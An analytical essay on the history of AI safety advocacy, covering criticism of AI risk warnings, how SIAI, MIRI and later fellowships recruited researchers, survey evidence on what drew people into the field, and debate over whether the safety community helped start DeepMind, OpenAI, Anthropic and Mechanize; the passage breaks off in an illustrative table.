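Some critics think that warnings about powerful AI mainly help the companies that sell it. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims but calls the result frightening. When the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause in training more powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter inflated what AI could do. They thought it drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

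The charge is plausible because a warning and an advertisement can contain the same claim. If a company says its model is too dangerous to release, customers can conclude that it is very capable. They could draw that conclusion about Mythos Preview when Anthropic limited access to it because of its hacking skills.

But people with nothing to sell give the same warning. SIAI warned about AGI when there was no product to promote, and struggled to raise money. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks. Companies in other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products, as tobacco firms did for decades. A company that says its product might kill everyone also invites lawsuits and regulation, though critics such as Sacks think large companies may welcome the regulation.

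A company's motives don't determine whether its claim is true. Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting Mythos Preview as highly capable at hacking, but AISI then tested the model and confirmed much of the claim on simulated networks. The critics have a stronger case when nobody outside the company can check a claim, or when a forecast is so vague that no result could contradict it.

Some people who share the fear had a different objection in 2023. They worried that if AGI took decades to arrive, the public would remember the warnings as a false alarm and ignore later ones when the danger was greatest. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would think the subject had been foolish. Three years later, the second group looks closer to being right, at least about AI's progress. But campaigners who give a date for catastrophe still lose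 credibility if the date passes without one, so it is safer to warn about abilities that others can test.

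## How safety groups looked for researchers: rationality writing, workshops and fellowships

Safety groups also needed researchers. Recruiting them was awkward for SIAI, because anyone able to make AGI safe could probably also help build it. An advertisement for brilliant AI programmers would mostly have reached people who wanted to build AGI, and they would have learned from it that a serious group thought AGI was possible.

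SIAI also wanted researchers who would abandon a design if they could not show that it was safe. Carl Shulman wrote in 2011 that having such people was one of the main purposes of a small Friendly AI team. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire". Most technical jobs reward programmers for finishing things, and someone who has spent five years on a design badly wants to believe it is safe. A programming test won't show who would throw the work away. SIAI looked for such people among the readers of Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason.

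### The essays and the novel

Yudkowsky wrote most of these essays, known as the Sequences, between 2006 and 2009. There are hundreds of them, on subjects such as probability, common errors of judgement, the ways people defend beliefs they ought to give up, and AI. An engineer learns nothing about building AI from an essay on wishful thinking, so the essays were a fairly safe kind of publicity, although Yudkowsky did tell readers in the ones on AI that AGI would matter enormously.

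Finishing the Sequences took patience and some willingness to be told that one is wrong. LessWrong added a second test, because readers argued in the comments and SIAI's staff could see who changed their minds. The novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015, reached many more people but was much less selective. Its Harry has read a lot of science and tries to investigate magic by experiment. A teenager could enjoy it without caring about AI, and some readers then looked for Yudkowsky's other work.

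Reading about changing one's mind is easier than doing it, and using Yudkowsky's essays as a filter may mostly select people who agree with him. A critic on LessWrong made a harsher version of this point in 2011, calling the essays a brilliant public relations stunt. The critic argued that Yudkowsky, who had no degree, would otherwise have looked like a crank predicting doom, but that studying biases and probability made him seem unlikely to be deluded. In the critic's view, the essays led clever nonconformists towards the conclusion that it was rational to give SIAI money.

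The forum's history counts against the strongest form of this charge. LessWrong's readers included persistent critics of SIAI and voted Karnofsky's long critique of the institute to the top of the site. So the essays attracted people who would argue with their author, but SIAI had trouble recruiting those readers as staff.

### Shulman and Dai on what the writing had achieved

In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, a reader complained that almost no academics believed SIAI was doing high-quality research, which would make it hard to recruit through professors. Shulman replied that several philosophers, including Chalmers and Bostrom, had found the institute's work useful, but admitted it had no PhDs on its staff. Yudkowsky had done most of the Friendly AI research, and for several years he had been busy with his essays, LessWrong and a book, "in part to recruit a more substantial team". Shulman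 thought the big problems were recruiting and secrecy.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and a regular on the forum, pointed out that all this writing had not yet brought SIAI a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. He granted that a few people were almost certainly doing more and better research because of the Sequences. He asked whether SIAI had expected this result, and whether the writing was about to have a snowball effect or had already done all it could.

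Shulman answered that growing numbers of very talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest, and that some had started PhDs in AI. SIAI had no core team for them to join, but Yudkowsky planned to return to AI full time after his book. Shulman was confident that, with plenty of money, SIAI could gradually assemble a competent team from people he already knew. Some would have PhDs from the best departments or mathematics contest results that only one person in 100,000 could match. He was less sure that SIAI could attract a large share of the world's best talent. The Manhattan Project had employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates, far more than worked on AI.

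Dai remarked that Shulman had not answered him directly, and asked at what level of talent such a team would start to do more good than harm. The team might create an unfriendly AI by accident during an experiment, or build one it wrongly believed to be friendly. It might leak discoveries that helped others build one, or start an arms race. Dai worried that SIAI would go ahead as soon as it had the money and the people, without weighing these dangers properly.

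Shulman doubted that talent was the right thing to measure, because it makes people more likely to bring about both good and bad outcomes. He cared more about how honestly the team's members reasoned, what motivated them (which SIAI could investigate through background checks) and what kind of institution they worked in. He also wanted the team to find out whether a theory of friendliness was feasible before writing any code. He planned to influence who joined and what information they saw.

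Some invented numbers illustrate his point about talent. Suppose a team has a 20% chance of completing a design for an AGI, half of such designs are safe, and the team recognises and abandons 90% of the unsafe ones. It then has a 10% chance of building a safe AGI and a 1% chance of building an unsafe one. If it recognises and abandons only 20% of the unsafe designs, the chance of building an unsafe AGI rises to 8%. A more talented team that is twice as likely to complete a design has double both chances in either case, but the ratio between them still depends on its willingness to stop when a design is unsafe.

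Dai then asked Shulman to assume that everything except talent was ideal, and sketched a chart of how the outcomes might change with ability. Shulman expected such a team to set very high standards of proof and to recognise its own limits, so he thought most of the projects that ended in disaster on Dai's chart would instead build nothing. He added that SIAI would have to aim for this self-restraint when choosing people, and that he could not guarantee it.

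Dai's answer was the strongest argument in the exchange. He feared that the team's proof that a design was safe would contain an error or rely on a faulty definition of safety. Cryptographers still made both mistakes after decades of practice. In the example with invented numbers, a team fully willing to abandon unsafe designs would still keep the ones it had wrongly proved safe. Someone objected that proofs about ordinary algorithms fail less often. Dai replied that ordinary algorithms are easier to test and their correct behaviour is easier to define. He thought friendliness was harder than cryptography in both respects.

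Another participant was confident that a team of people like him would be very unlikely to build an unfriendly AI, because he knew when he understood something and when he did not. He would not have trusted people a couple of levels worse at rejecting false ideas. The Sequences try to teach roughly this ability, but people who lack it can be just as confident that they have it.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, quoted Dai's comment about proofs and thought it understated the danger. He wrote that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked SIAI's argument for a design, he would still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%. If he was right, even excellent recruiting could not have made SIAI's plan safe, and the best recruits would have been the ones who told SIAI to change it.

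### Recruiting by publishing problems

Open discussions on LessWrong about decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose, had made real progress and created a pool of interested people, some of whom became SIAI's research associates. Dai also suggested that SIAI could attract strategists in the same way, by explaining the reasons for its decisions in public.

Muehlhauser expected to learn more from an hour each with Christiano and Bostrom than from four hours writing up his thinking for strangers. He also feared that readers without the background would decide he was crazy. He thought decision theory had attracted people because they could see results, whereas nobody might ever know if one strategy had been better than another. Anna Salamon said that the similar explanations she had given were excuses, and that she had actually feared alienating people and starting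 conflicts she could not predict.

A published problem is inexpensive and tests ability more directly than an essay does, because a reader who solves part of it has already shown some of the skill the job needs. But this approach works only for problems that are safe to publish, and Shulman had said in the same discussion that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building AGI. Decision theory was abstract enough to be fairly safe, but for the same reason it attracted a particular sort of mathematician and few people who knew how to build things.

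### The Summit, the fellows and the workshops

SIAI also met people through the Singularity Summit, which it first held at Stanford in 2006. The conference became an annual event with well-known speakers and audiences of hundreds, and by 2011 it made a small profit, according to Karnofsky's notes. The Summit was good for meeting donors and academics, but anyone could buy a ticket, so attendance was weak evidence of a person's motives. SIAI sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Californian education company, in 2012.

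The visiting fellows programme was much smaller and let staff assess each person more closely. Fellows lived with SIAI's staff for a few months and received room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. In early 2011 they were working on models of friendliness, on decision theory and on why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. The programme cost about $15,000 a month, which would come to $180,000 over a full year, more than a third of SIAI's spending. The staff said the donations it brought in had almost covered its cost, which suggests that it was finding supporters as well as researchers.

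In the discussion under *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one reader argued that SIAI could not expand the way a health charity can, and had to keep money ready for the right people when they appeared. Another found this plausible but replied that SIAI still had to make the case, for example by listing the ideas fellows had come up with and the people it would have hired with enough money.

That version of the programme was due to end in March 2011. SIAI planned to follow it with a "Rationality Bootcamp" that would teach reasoning directly, from the first week of June to mid-August. Salamon and others continued this teaching at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate non-profit founded in 2012 that ran short courses for paying participants. CFAR and MIRI later ran joint programmes on AI risk, including a summer fellowship.

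MIRI began holding research workshops in November 2012, when four people spent a week on problems in mathematical logic. Later workshops were larger and let MIRI watch possible recruits at work. Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google, discovered LessWrong in 2013, attended a workshop that December, joined MIRI's staff the next year and became its executive director in 2015. So the essays did eventually help SIAI's successor recruit a full-time researcher, but it also took a workshop, and about two years longer than the period Dai was complaining about.

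### Courses, paid fellowships and career advice

Most newcomers now arrive by other routes. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the British career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Funding grew even faster. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $400 million, and it planned to give over $1 billion in 2026.

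Much of the recruiting came through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its student groups, conferences and advisers steered many people towards AI. People once found the movement mainly through LessWrong, where 39% of effective altruists in a 2014 survey had first heard of it. By 2024 that share was below 10%, while the share who had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours had risen from a few per cent to about 16%.

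BlueDot Impact teaches online courses on AI safety and helps its students find jobs. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021 with a team of seven, and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. Many would have entered the field anyway, but if even a tenth of them joined because of the courses, BlueDot has added nearly 100 people to it.

The figure of nearly 1,000 is hard to reconcile with the estimate for the whole field. If only a little over a thousand people worked on AI safety in 2025, almost all of them would have to be BlueDot's former students. The field has probably grown since that count, and the two figures may define a safety job differently. Some people may also have already had such a job when they took a course, in which case BlueDot trained them but did not recruit them.

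MATS, a more intensive programme, pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for several months. It began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, repeats MATS's own figures: 80% of participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and 10% founded an organisation in the field. The review warns that other programmes, particularly short or remote ones, probably place fewer people, because MATS is well known and can choose its fellows carefully.

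Many fellowships now accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, the review expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to complete a research fellowship in 2026. 80,000 Hours similarly estimates about 2,000 people in research fellowships, and only about 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. Some people do several fellowships, so the number of newcomers will be smaller, but the 2026 fellows could still outnumber everyone who worked in the field in 2025.

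Finding enough beginners is therefore no longer the main difficulty. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about the people they needed, and found that experienced researchers were scarce and that organisations preferred recruits who could work with little supervision. People to run the recruiting are also hard to find. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help organise the fellowship.

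### What people say brought them in

Open Philanthropy made the most detailed attempt to find out which routes worked. Between September and November 2020, it surveyed 217 people who were doing, or might do, work intended to improve the long-term future, a large part of it on AI safety. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the funder mainly invited people it or its advisers already expected to do a lot of good.

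Open Philanthropy asked people to think of anything since their teenage years that had increased the good they could expect to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. The 217 respondents then chose the four most important things, giving 867 answers that ranged from "my mom" to particular books. Between 45% and 50% of the answers clearly had to do with effective altruism or neighbouring communities such as LessWrong.

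The survey also asked people to rate 34 organisations, authors and meeting places. Organisations received 60–70% of the credit, written works 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites 10–20%. Rose ranks Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writings among the strongest influences on every measure, along with 80,000 Hours, FHI and local groups. LessWrong and CFAR did well on some measures and less well on others. No single influence got more than 10% of the points.

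Personal contact also mattered. Open Philanthropy found that another person was involved in some way when 79 of the 217 (36%) first encountered these ideas. Half of those who gave their age were 20 or younger at the time. When people listed their few largest influences, conversations with particular people got about 30% of the credit, twice as much as written works.

A second survey, from 2023, shows more clearly how individuals entered the field. Asya Bergal, who works on recruiting at Coefficient Giving, published results from 329 people in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). They included employees of AI companies, staff of safety organisations and promising beginners. They were asked to name the four things that had most influenced their careers, without a list to choose from. Some of their answers follow.

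| Influence | Share naming it | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| LessWrong | 4% | 12 |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course | 2% | 5 |

The figures for MATS and the online course are low mostly because both were new and the answers mainly describe influences from 2020 to 2022. Yudkowsky's result is more surprising, because one in nine people put his work among their top four influences over a decade after he had written most of the Sequences.

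In early 2026 Bergal also asked several people in the field for their stories. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's novel at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it, but still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours during his degree persuaded him to explore AI safety despite his uncertainty about it. He later nearly accepted a job at a trading firm, but chose a year of internships instead. Ryan Kidd, who has helped to run MATS since 2022, read the same novel and LessWrong at school, but did not expect AGI soon until he came across the idea again around 2020. Both had done this reading years before other people and a practical opportunity led them to careers in the field.

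### Why the surveys flatter recruiters

All these surveys are limited because they question the people who stayed. Rose says the 2020 data are mainly about success stories and contain little about people who turned back or never started. Respondents reported negative experiences more often with rationalist organisations and writings than with others. Anyone those writings had driven away completely would not have been in the sample, so the real number of bad experiences was probably higher.

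A survey of safety researchers also doesn't show how often a channel fails. Suppose an online course reaches 1,000 people and 50 of them go into safety research, while a workshop reaches 20 people and 10 do. The course would look five times as important in the survey, even though it succeeded with only 5% of its participants, compared with half for the workshop. If the course also led 200 people to take jobs building AI, the survey wouldn't count them.

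Who is asked can also favour particular channels. The 2023 sample came partly from organisations that recruit people, and respondents knew that the questions came from their funder. About 60% of them named a programme that the funder was paying for. The 2024 survey of effective altruists suggests how large such an effect can be. When its researchers removed everyone whom 80,000 Hours had referred to the survey, the share who had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%.

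Another problem is that people judged their own "impact". Open Philanthropy found that OpenAI scored very well in 2020 once it gave more weight to the people it considered most promising. It explained that OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased the good they could do. Someone who thinks OpenAI made AI more dangerous would count the same answers as evidence of harm.

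Despite these faults, the surveys are decent evidence that deliberate recruiting changed some careers. People named specific groups, calls and books without prompting, and several of Bergal's interviewees described other jobs they had nearly taken. The surveys are much weaker evidence about which channel should get more funding. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could run a controlled test fairly easily by choosing at random among those who narrowly qualify, then comparing the careers of those it accepted and rejected five years later.

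### Cost, yield and motive

Writing costs little per reader, but it was expensive for SIAI. SIAI paid Yudkowsky, its main researcher, about $80,000 a year, and lost even more because he did little research while he wrote. By the standard of 2011, this was a poor use of money and time. It looks much better now, because the essays and the novel attracted recruits for years at almost no extra cost. Few people could repeat this, though. Bergal thinks that writing has to be exceptionally good to have much effect, whereas an ordinary workshop can change careers if it brings together people at a similar stage.

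Courses reach far more people per staff member than workshops do, and fellowships place a larger share of their participants. Coefficient Giving's team for this work gave away over $150 million in 2025, more than 800 times the yearly cost of SIAI's visiting fellows. That money paid for student groups, courses, conferences and shared offices as well as fellowships, so dividing it by the number of new researchers would not show the cost per researcher of any one channel.

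None of these channels is a very good way to judge people's motives. The Summit's organisers hardly tried, and the staff of an online course can learn only a little about each student. Fellowship mentors can watch someone for months, much as SIAI did with its visitors, but most fellowships select mainly for research skill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that people without a strong commitment to the cause are less likely to stay in the field, but that a programme makes more difference when one of them does stay.

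Suppose a fellowship takes 100 committed people and 80 go into safety, 70 of whom would have done so anyway. It has added ten safety researchers. A second fellowship takes 100 people who are merely curious, and 40 go into safety, ten of whom would have done so anyway. It has added 30 researchers, but it has also trained 60 people who went elsewhere with better AI skills. Whether it did more good than the first depends on what those 60 people do.

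Applicants' motives have also become harder to judge since safety work became a possible career. In 2009, a person who read hundreds of essays about reasoning and then offered to help SIAI could expect little money and some ridicule. An applicant in 2026 may care just as much, but a fellowship can lead to a good salary, and AI companies pay some researchers millions of dollars. Shulman's background checks and months of observation would still help, but few programmes could do this for thousands of applicants. Recruiters also disagree about what they are selecting for. In the comments on Bergal's post, one person hoped that recent efforts would produce few new employees for the AI companies, and called that "a plus not a minus".

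## Whether those channels also produced builders of AI

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few respectable people took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He thought Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

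Yudkowsky had warned for more than 20 years that AI could kill everyone. Altman also posted a selfie with him that month, according to TIME (2023). At the time, Yudkowsky was starting a round of interviews in which he told people not to build such systems at all.

If Altman was right, the writing and conferences that brought people into safety research also helped start the companies that safety researchers worry about most. Surveys of safety researchers can't show this, because they rarely reach people who went on to build AI. The companies' origins are better evidence, although much of the record consists of what founders and investors said years later.

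### DeepMind

Thiel was close to SIAI before he had heard of DeepMind. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes him as an adviser to the institute and mentions a party at his San Francisco house that opened the second Singularity Summit. The "Singularity" is the point at which machines start improving themselves faster than people can follow. At the 2009 Summit he sat on a panel with Yudkowsky. The New Atlantis reports that he said that once he found out about the Singularity, it had been natural to get on board and "save the world".

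Legg and Hassabis met in 2009, when Legg was a researcher at University College London. They founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Summit in August 2010. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested a little over $2 million.

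Accounts differ about who deserves the credit. In some, Yudkowsky made the introduction himself. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, gives more credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund who championed the investment when most people saw AI as a dead end. Shortform's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby adds that Thiel encouraged his partners to make unpopular bets. These accounts are compatible, since Thiel could have met Hassabis at the Summit and left Nosek to argue for the deal.

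Less evidence supports the story, common among effective altruists, that Yudkowsky accidentally persuaded one of DeepMind's founders to work on AGI. The founder is presumably Legg, who has traced his interest to Kurzweil's book. TIME mentions that he once worked for Goertzel, so years before Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, he had an employer who wanted to build AGI. Legg certainly knew Yudkowsky's work, and SIAI's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his research on machine superintelligence, but he seems to have already been heading towards work on AGI.

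So SIAI probably did more to help DeepMind find money than to give its founders the idea. How much that help mattered depends on how long they would otherwise have looked for funding. Few investors wanted to fund an AGI company in 2010, which suggests a long search. But in 2012 a neural network built by Sutskever and two colleagues in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and technology companies began competing for people with DeepMind's skills. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started a year or two later, or its founders might have joined Google separately.

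Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. SIAI had persuaded him that AGI was dangerous, but he still thought it worth investing in a company that wanted to build it, because an investor might have some influence. Thiel's views moved further from SIAI's. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* notes that he spoke at effective altruists' first summit in 2013. In a September 2025 lecture, he said that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

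### OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. In August, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and warned that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He did not want Google to control AGI, and the next year he helped found OpenAI as a rival. But Musk says he listed AI as a student among five things that would most affect humanity's future, and he had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Bostrom may have made him more afraid without being the reason he got involved.

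The link to Altman is easier to document. In two blog posts in early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and praised Bostrom's book. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI. Three months after the first post, he sent Musk his email about getting to AGI before Google.

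Altman's accounts of his motives are hard to reconcile. In May 2023, three months after crediting Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision, he told a London audience that he had got involved with AI because it was "the obvious next thing" that would affect society (VC Cafe, *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London*, 2023). Yet he also remembers that AGI was so far from the mainstream in 2014 that pursuing it could ruin a career, and he jokes that he "stalked" Sutskever to recruit him (Fortune, 2025). If AGI was that disreputable, writers who made it sound serious could have made a real difference to a new laboratory. But Sutskever was already a leading AI researcher at Google, so OpenAI did not bring him into the field.

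Altman meant his remark about Yudkowsky as praise because he thought acceleration could be good. Three weeks later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he argued that the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He expected this to leave a smaller overhang of computing power and let people learn from each system before the next. Scott Alexander replied in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, that this was a case for releasing one AI, then waiting for society to adapt and researchers to learn what they could before releasing another. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February.

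### Yudkowsky's verdict on OpenAI

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among the people working on AGI. He thought nothing else the people behind the launch had done in their lives could matter in comparison.

One effective altruist saw that this verdict could also count against Yudkowsky's own side. If launching OpenAI did so much harm, even a small part in causing the launch could outweigh everything else the people who popularised AI safety had achieved. This follows only if they did help cause the launch and Yudkowsky was right about the harm.

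LessWrong users debated the harm OpenAI had done in the thread *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. A supporter of Yudkowsky's view thought OpenAI had given the world two leading AGI laboratories instead of one, which made it harder to agree to slow down. In his view, it had also put more pressure on researchers to publish everything, and its publication of the scaling laws had attracted investment and new competitors. He accepted that all this would presumably have happened eventually, and that founding OpenAI might not have been a bad thing if a race was inevitable.

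Another user doubted that developers would have cooperated in those six years even without OpenAI. Someone else pointed out that DeepMind was much richer. If DeepMind had been first to release something like GPT-3, it might have needed less time to turn that discovery into AGI, leaving everyone else with less warning. One reader noted that Christiano had worked at OpenAI for years, but the supporter answered that most of its best safety researchers had since left and could probably have worked at DeepMind instead. This seems right, and if OpenAI's safety staff could have found similar jobs elsewhere, so could many of its engineers.

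A person who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years said in the discussion that the subject had made them anxious countless times and that newer colleagues were suffering from it too. At least some of the people building AI there had accepted the warning and stayed.

### Anthropic and other breakaways

The connection is clearest at Anthropic. Amodei had discussed SIAI with Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011. A decade later, he and several colleagues left OpenAI, largely over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of effective altruism's biggest donors, led the next, which raised $580 million. Karnofsky, who had once asked SIAI for something impressive, joined the company in 2025.

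Much of Anthropic's early money and many of its staff therefore came from effective altruism. But several of the founders had already built GPT-3 at OpenAI, so the movement did not turn them into builders. Without its support, they might have stayed at OpenAI, and there would have been one fewer competitor at the frontier. Or they might have started the company anyway with money from ordinary investors, who were becoming much keener on AI by 2021.

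Some people in the community worried that they had helped to create the leading laboratories. In 2023, the team that runs LessWrong announced in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that it was closing the Berkeley office it had opened in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related subjects. One member of the team thought that ideas about AI safety, along with the rationalist and effective altruist communities, had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

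A reader agreed about Anthropic but wanted more evidence about OpenAI. Its founders had talked at events that effective altruists organised, but that does not mean OpenAI would not exist without them. The reader also asked how the office could have led to any new laboratory, since the people there seemed to think it was bad to bring AGI closer.

Founders have kept leaving AI companies to start new ones that they describe as safer. After Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence in 2024, a commenter on *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc* asked whether there was a disturbing pattern in which an engineer unhappy with one company starts another with a greater emphasis on safety, commercial pressure takes over, and the race gains a competitor. Cade Metz, a reporter who has written about AI's founders for years, thinks ambition and ego are part of the explanation. Wharton quotes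 him as saying that the founders believe only they can build AI safely, which "gives them reason to race ahead".

If Metz is right, a warning about AGI can lead even people who fully believe it to build AGI. Someone who thinks AGI will be dangerous in anyone else's hands has a stronger reason to build it than someone who expects an ordinary product.

### Mechanize

The founders of Mechanize had a different reason for building. In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced that they had left or were leaving Epoch AI to start the company. Epoch is a non-profit that studies trends in AI, and Open Philanthropy had provided much of its funding. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI could eventually do all the work in the economy. Besiroglu noted that the world pays more than $60 trillion a year in wages, which he called an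 "absurdly large" market, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*.

Fortune reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said he had huge respect for the founders' work at Epoch but expected the automation of most human labour to be a huge loss for most people.

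Some effective altruists thought that organisations in their movement should hire more carefully for shared values. Another commenter pointed them to an earlier post that supported faster AI development "so we can benefit earlier from it". The post's writer worried more about concentrated power than about a violent AI takeover. The commenter thought most effective altruists had never understood what Epoch stood for, and had assumed that anyone working close to AI safety must care about it. Barnett said he still considered himself an effective altruist because he used evidence to set priorities and cared about people everywhere. He said he disagreed with most of the movement about how fast AI should be developed.

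The critics also disagreed about what the founders had taken from Epoch. One person said that Open Philanthropy had in effect funded Mechanize, but others objected that it had only funded the founders' previous employer. Someone else thought that asking researchers not to use what they had learnt was pointless, because nobody could enforce such a request. He thought Epoch should instead have avoided projects likely to help developers, such as measuring how well AI uses a computer.

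Mechanize is good evidence that people trained with money meant for understanding AI can later speed up its development. The case does little to show that such funding speeds it up by much, because other companies were already selling training environments to the big laboratories.

Former safety staff can also influence builders without founding a laboratory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable fund and on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The long essay predicted AGI by about 2027 and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund. In November 2024, a congressional commission recommended a government programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, though no public evidence shows that the essay caused the recommendation. One effective altruist wrote of spending the day in tears and asked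 how the movement could have started an arms race. Another doubted that Aschenbrenner represented the movement.

### Counting the alumni

Individual cases cannot show how often people who enter AI through safety go on to capability research, and there are few figures. A fifth of MATS's earlier participants did not go into AI safety. They could be building AI, but they could also be studying, working in ordinary software or looking for a job.

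Counting these builders would also require defining capability research. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful and much easier to sell, so a researcher who does this at OpenAI could reasonably be counted as working on either safety or capabilities.

An employer's reputation is an even worse guide. A participant in the discussion of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* wrote, without giving figures, that most people at Anthropic worked on capabilities, partly to give the company advanced models for safety research. If he was right, a programme that counts every job at Anthropic as a success for safety will overstate its results.

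Recruiters have sometimes sent people to these companies deliberately. In 2021, an article called *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* told anyone who could contribute code to a major machine-learning library to apply to Anthropic, Cohere, Redwood Research, or the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of those five employers were building large AI models. An engineer who took a safety job at one of them could transfer to another team a year later without any recruiter hearing about it.

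A useful count would record what each participant was working on one, three and five years after the programme, including those who had stopped answering emails. It would also have to cover rejected applicants, since many participants who build AI would have done so without the programme.

### If someone else had built it

Many people who accept that the safety community helped to start these companies think the alternative would have been worse. One LessWrong user had expected AGI to come from finance or from "blind mercenary" organisations such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. He thought it was clearly better to have DeepMind and OpenAI in the lead, and credited Yudkowsky for this. But DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014, and OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft for money and computing power. Safety-minded founders did not keep Google and Microsoft out of AGI, though they may have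 influenced how those companies pursued it.

Legg used to tell DeepMind's job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that talking to him made her worry about her children's future. Anthropic had a chatbot in 2022 and held it back until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company whose founders dismissed AI risk seems unlikely to have warned applicants this way or held back a chatbot.

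Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar defence of Altman in November 2023, just after the company's board had dismissed and reinstated him. Achiam (2023) thought Altman's record on safety was far from perfect but much better than the next most likely outcomes. He disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI. He had opposed commercialising AI in 2019, so he had not always liked the company's direction.

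A founder's caution influences a laboratory only while the founder has power and is in a position to use it. In June 2026, Hassabis said he feared a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and asked for regulation (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Less than two months later, Google announced that he was handing over day-to-day control of DeepMind (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026).

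The defence also assumes that someone else would have started an AGI laboratory at about the same time. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, a 2023 LessWrong post, disputes this. It argues that believers in AGI were still driving work on it more than profit or competition between states, and that no other major organisation had a solid plan for getting there. It suggests that if the three companies closed, the idea might lapse, as good start-up ideas do when nobody picks them up.

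That was a plausible description of 2010, but it was already doubtful in 2023 and would be wrong now. Governments and the biggest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and they would continue even if the believers stopped. Any contribution the safety community made to the speed of AI development came mostly in the early years.

### How much harm one founder would have to do

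A single founder could cancel the work of many recruits, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 200 people work on safety and AGI will arrive in 20 years, which gives them 4,000 person-years of work. A series of essays adds 50 safety researchers at the start, raising the total to 5,000. It also inspires one reader, who would otherwise have done something else, to found a laboratory that brings AGI forward by *y* years. The total becomes 250 × (20 − *y*), which is 4,000 again if *y* is 4.

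| Founder brings AGI forward by | Safety work before AGI (person-years) | Change from having no essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 5,000 | +1,000 |
| 6 months | 4,875 | +875 |
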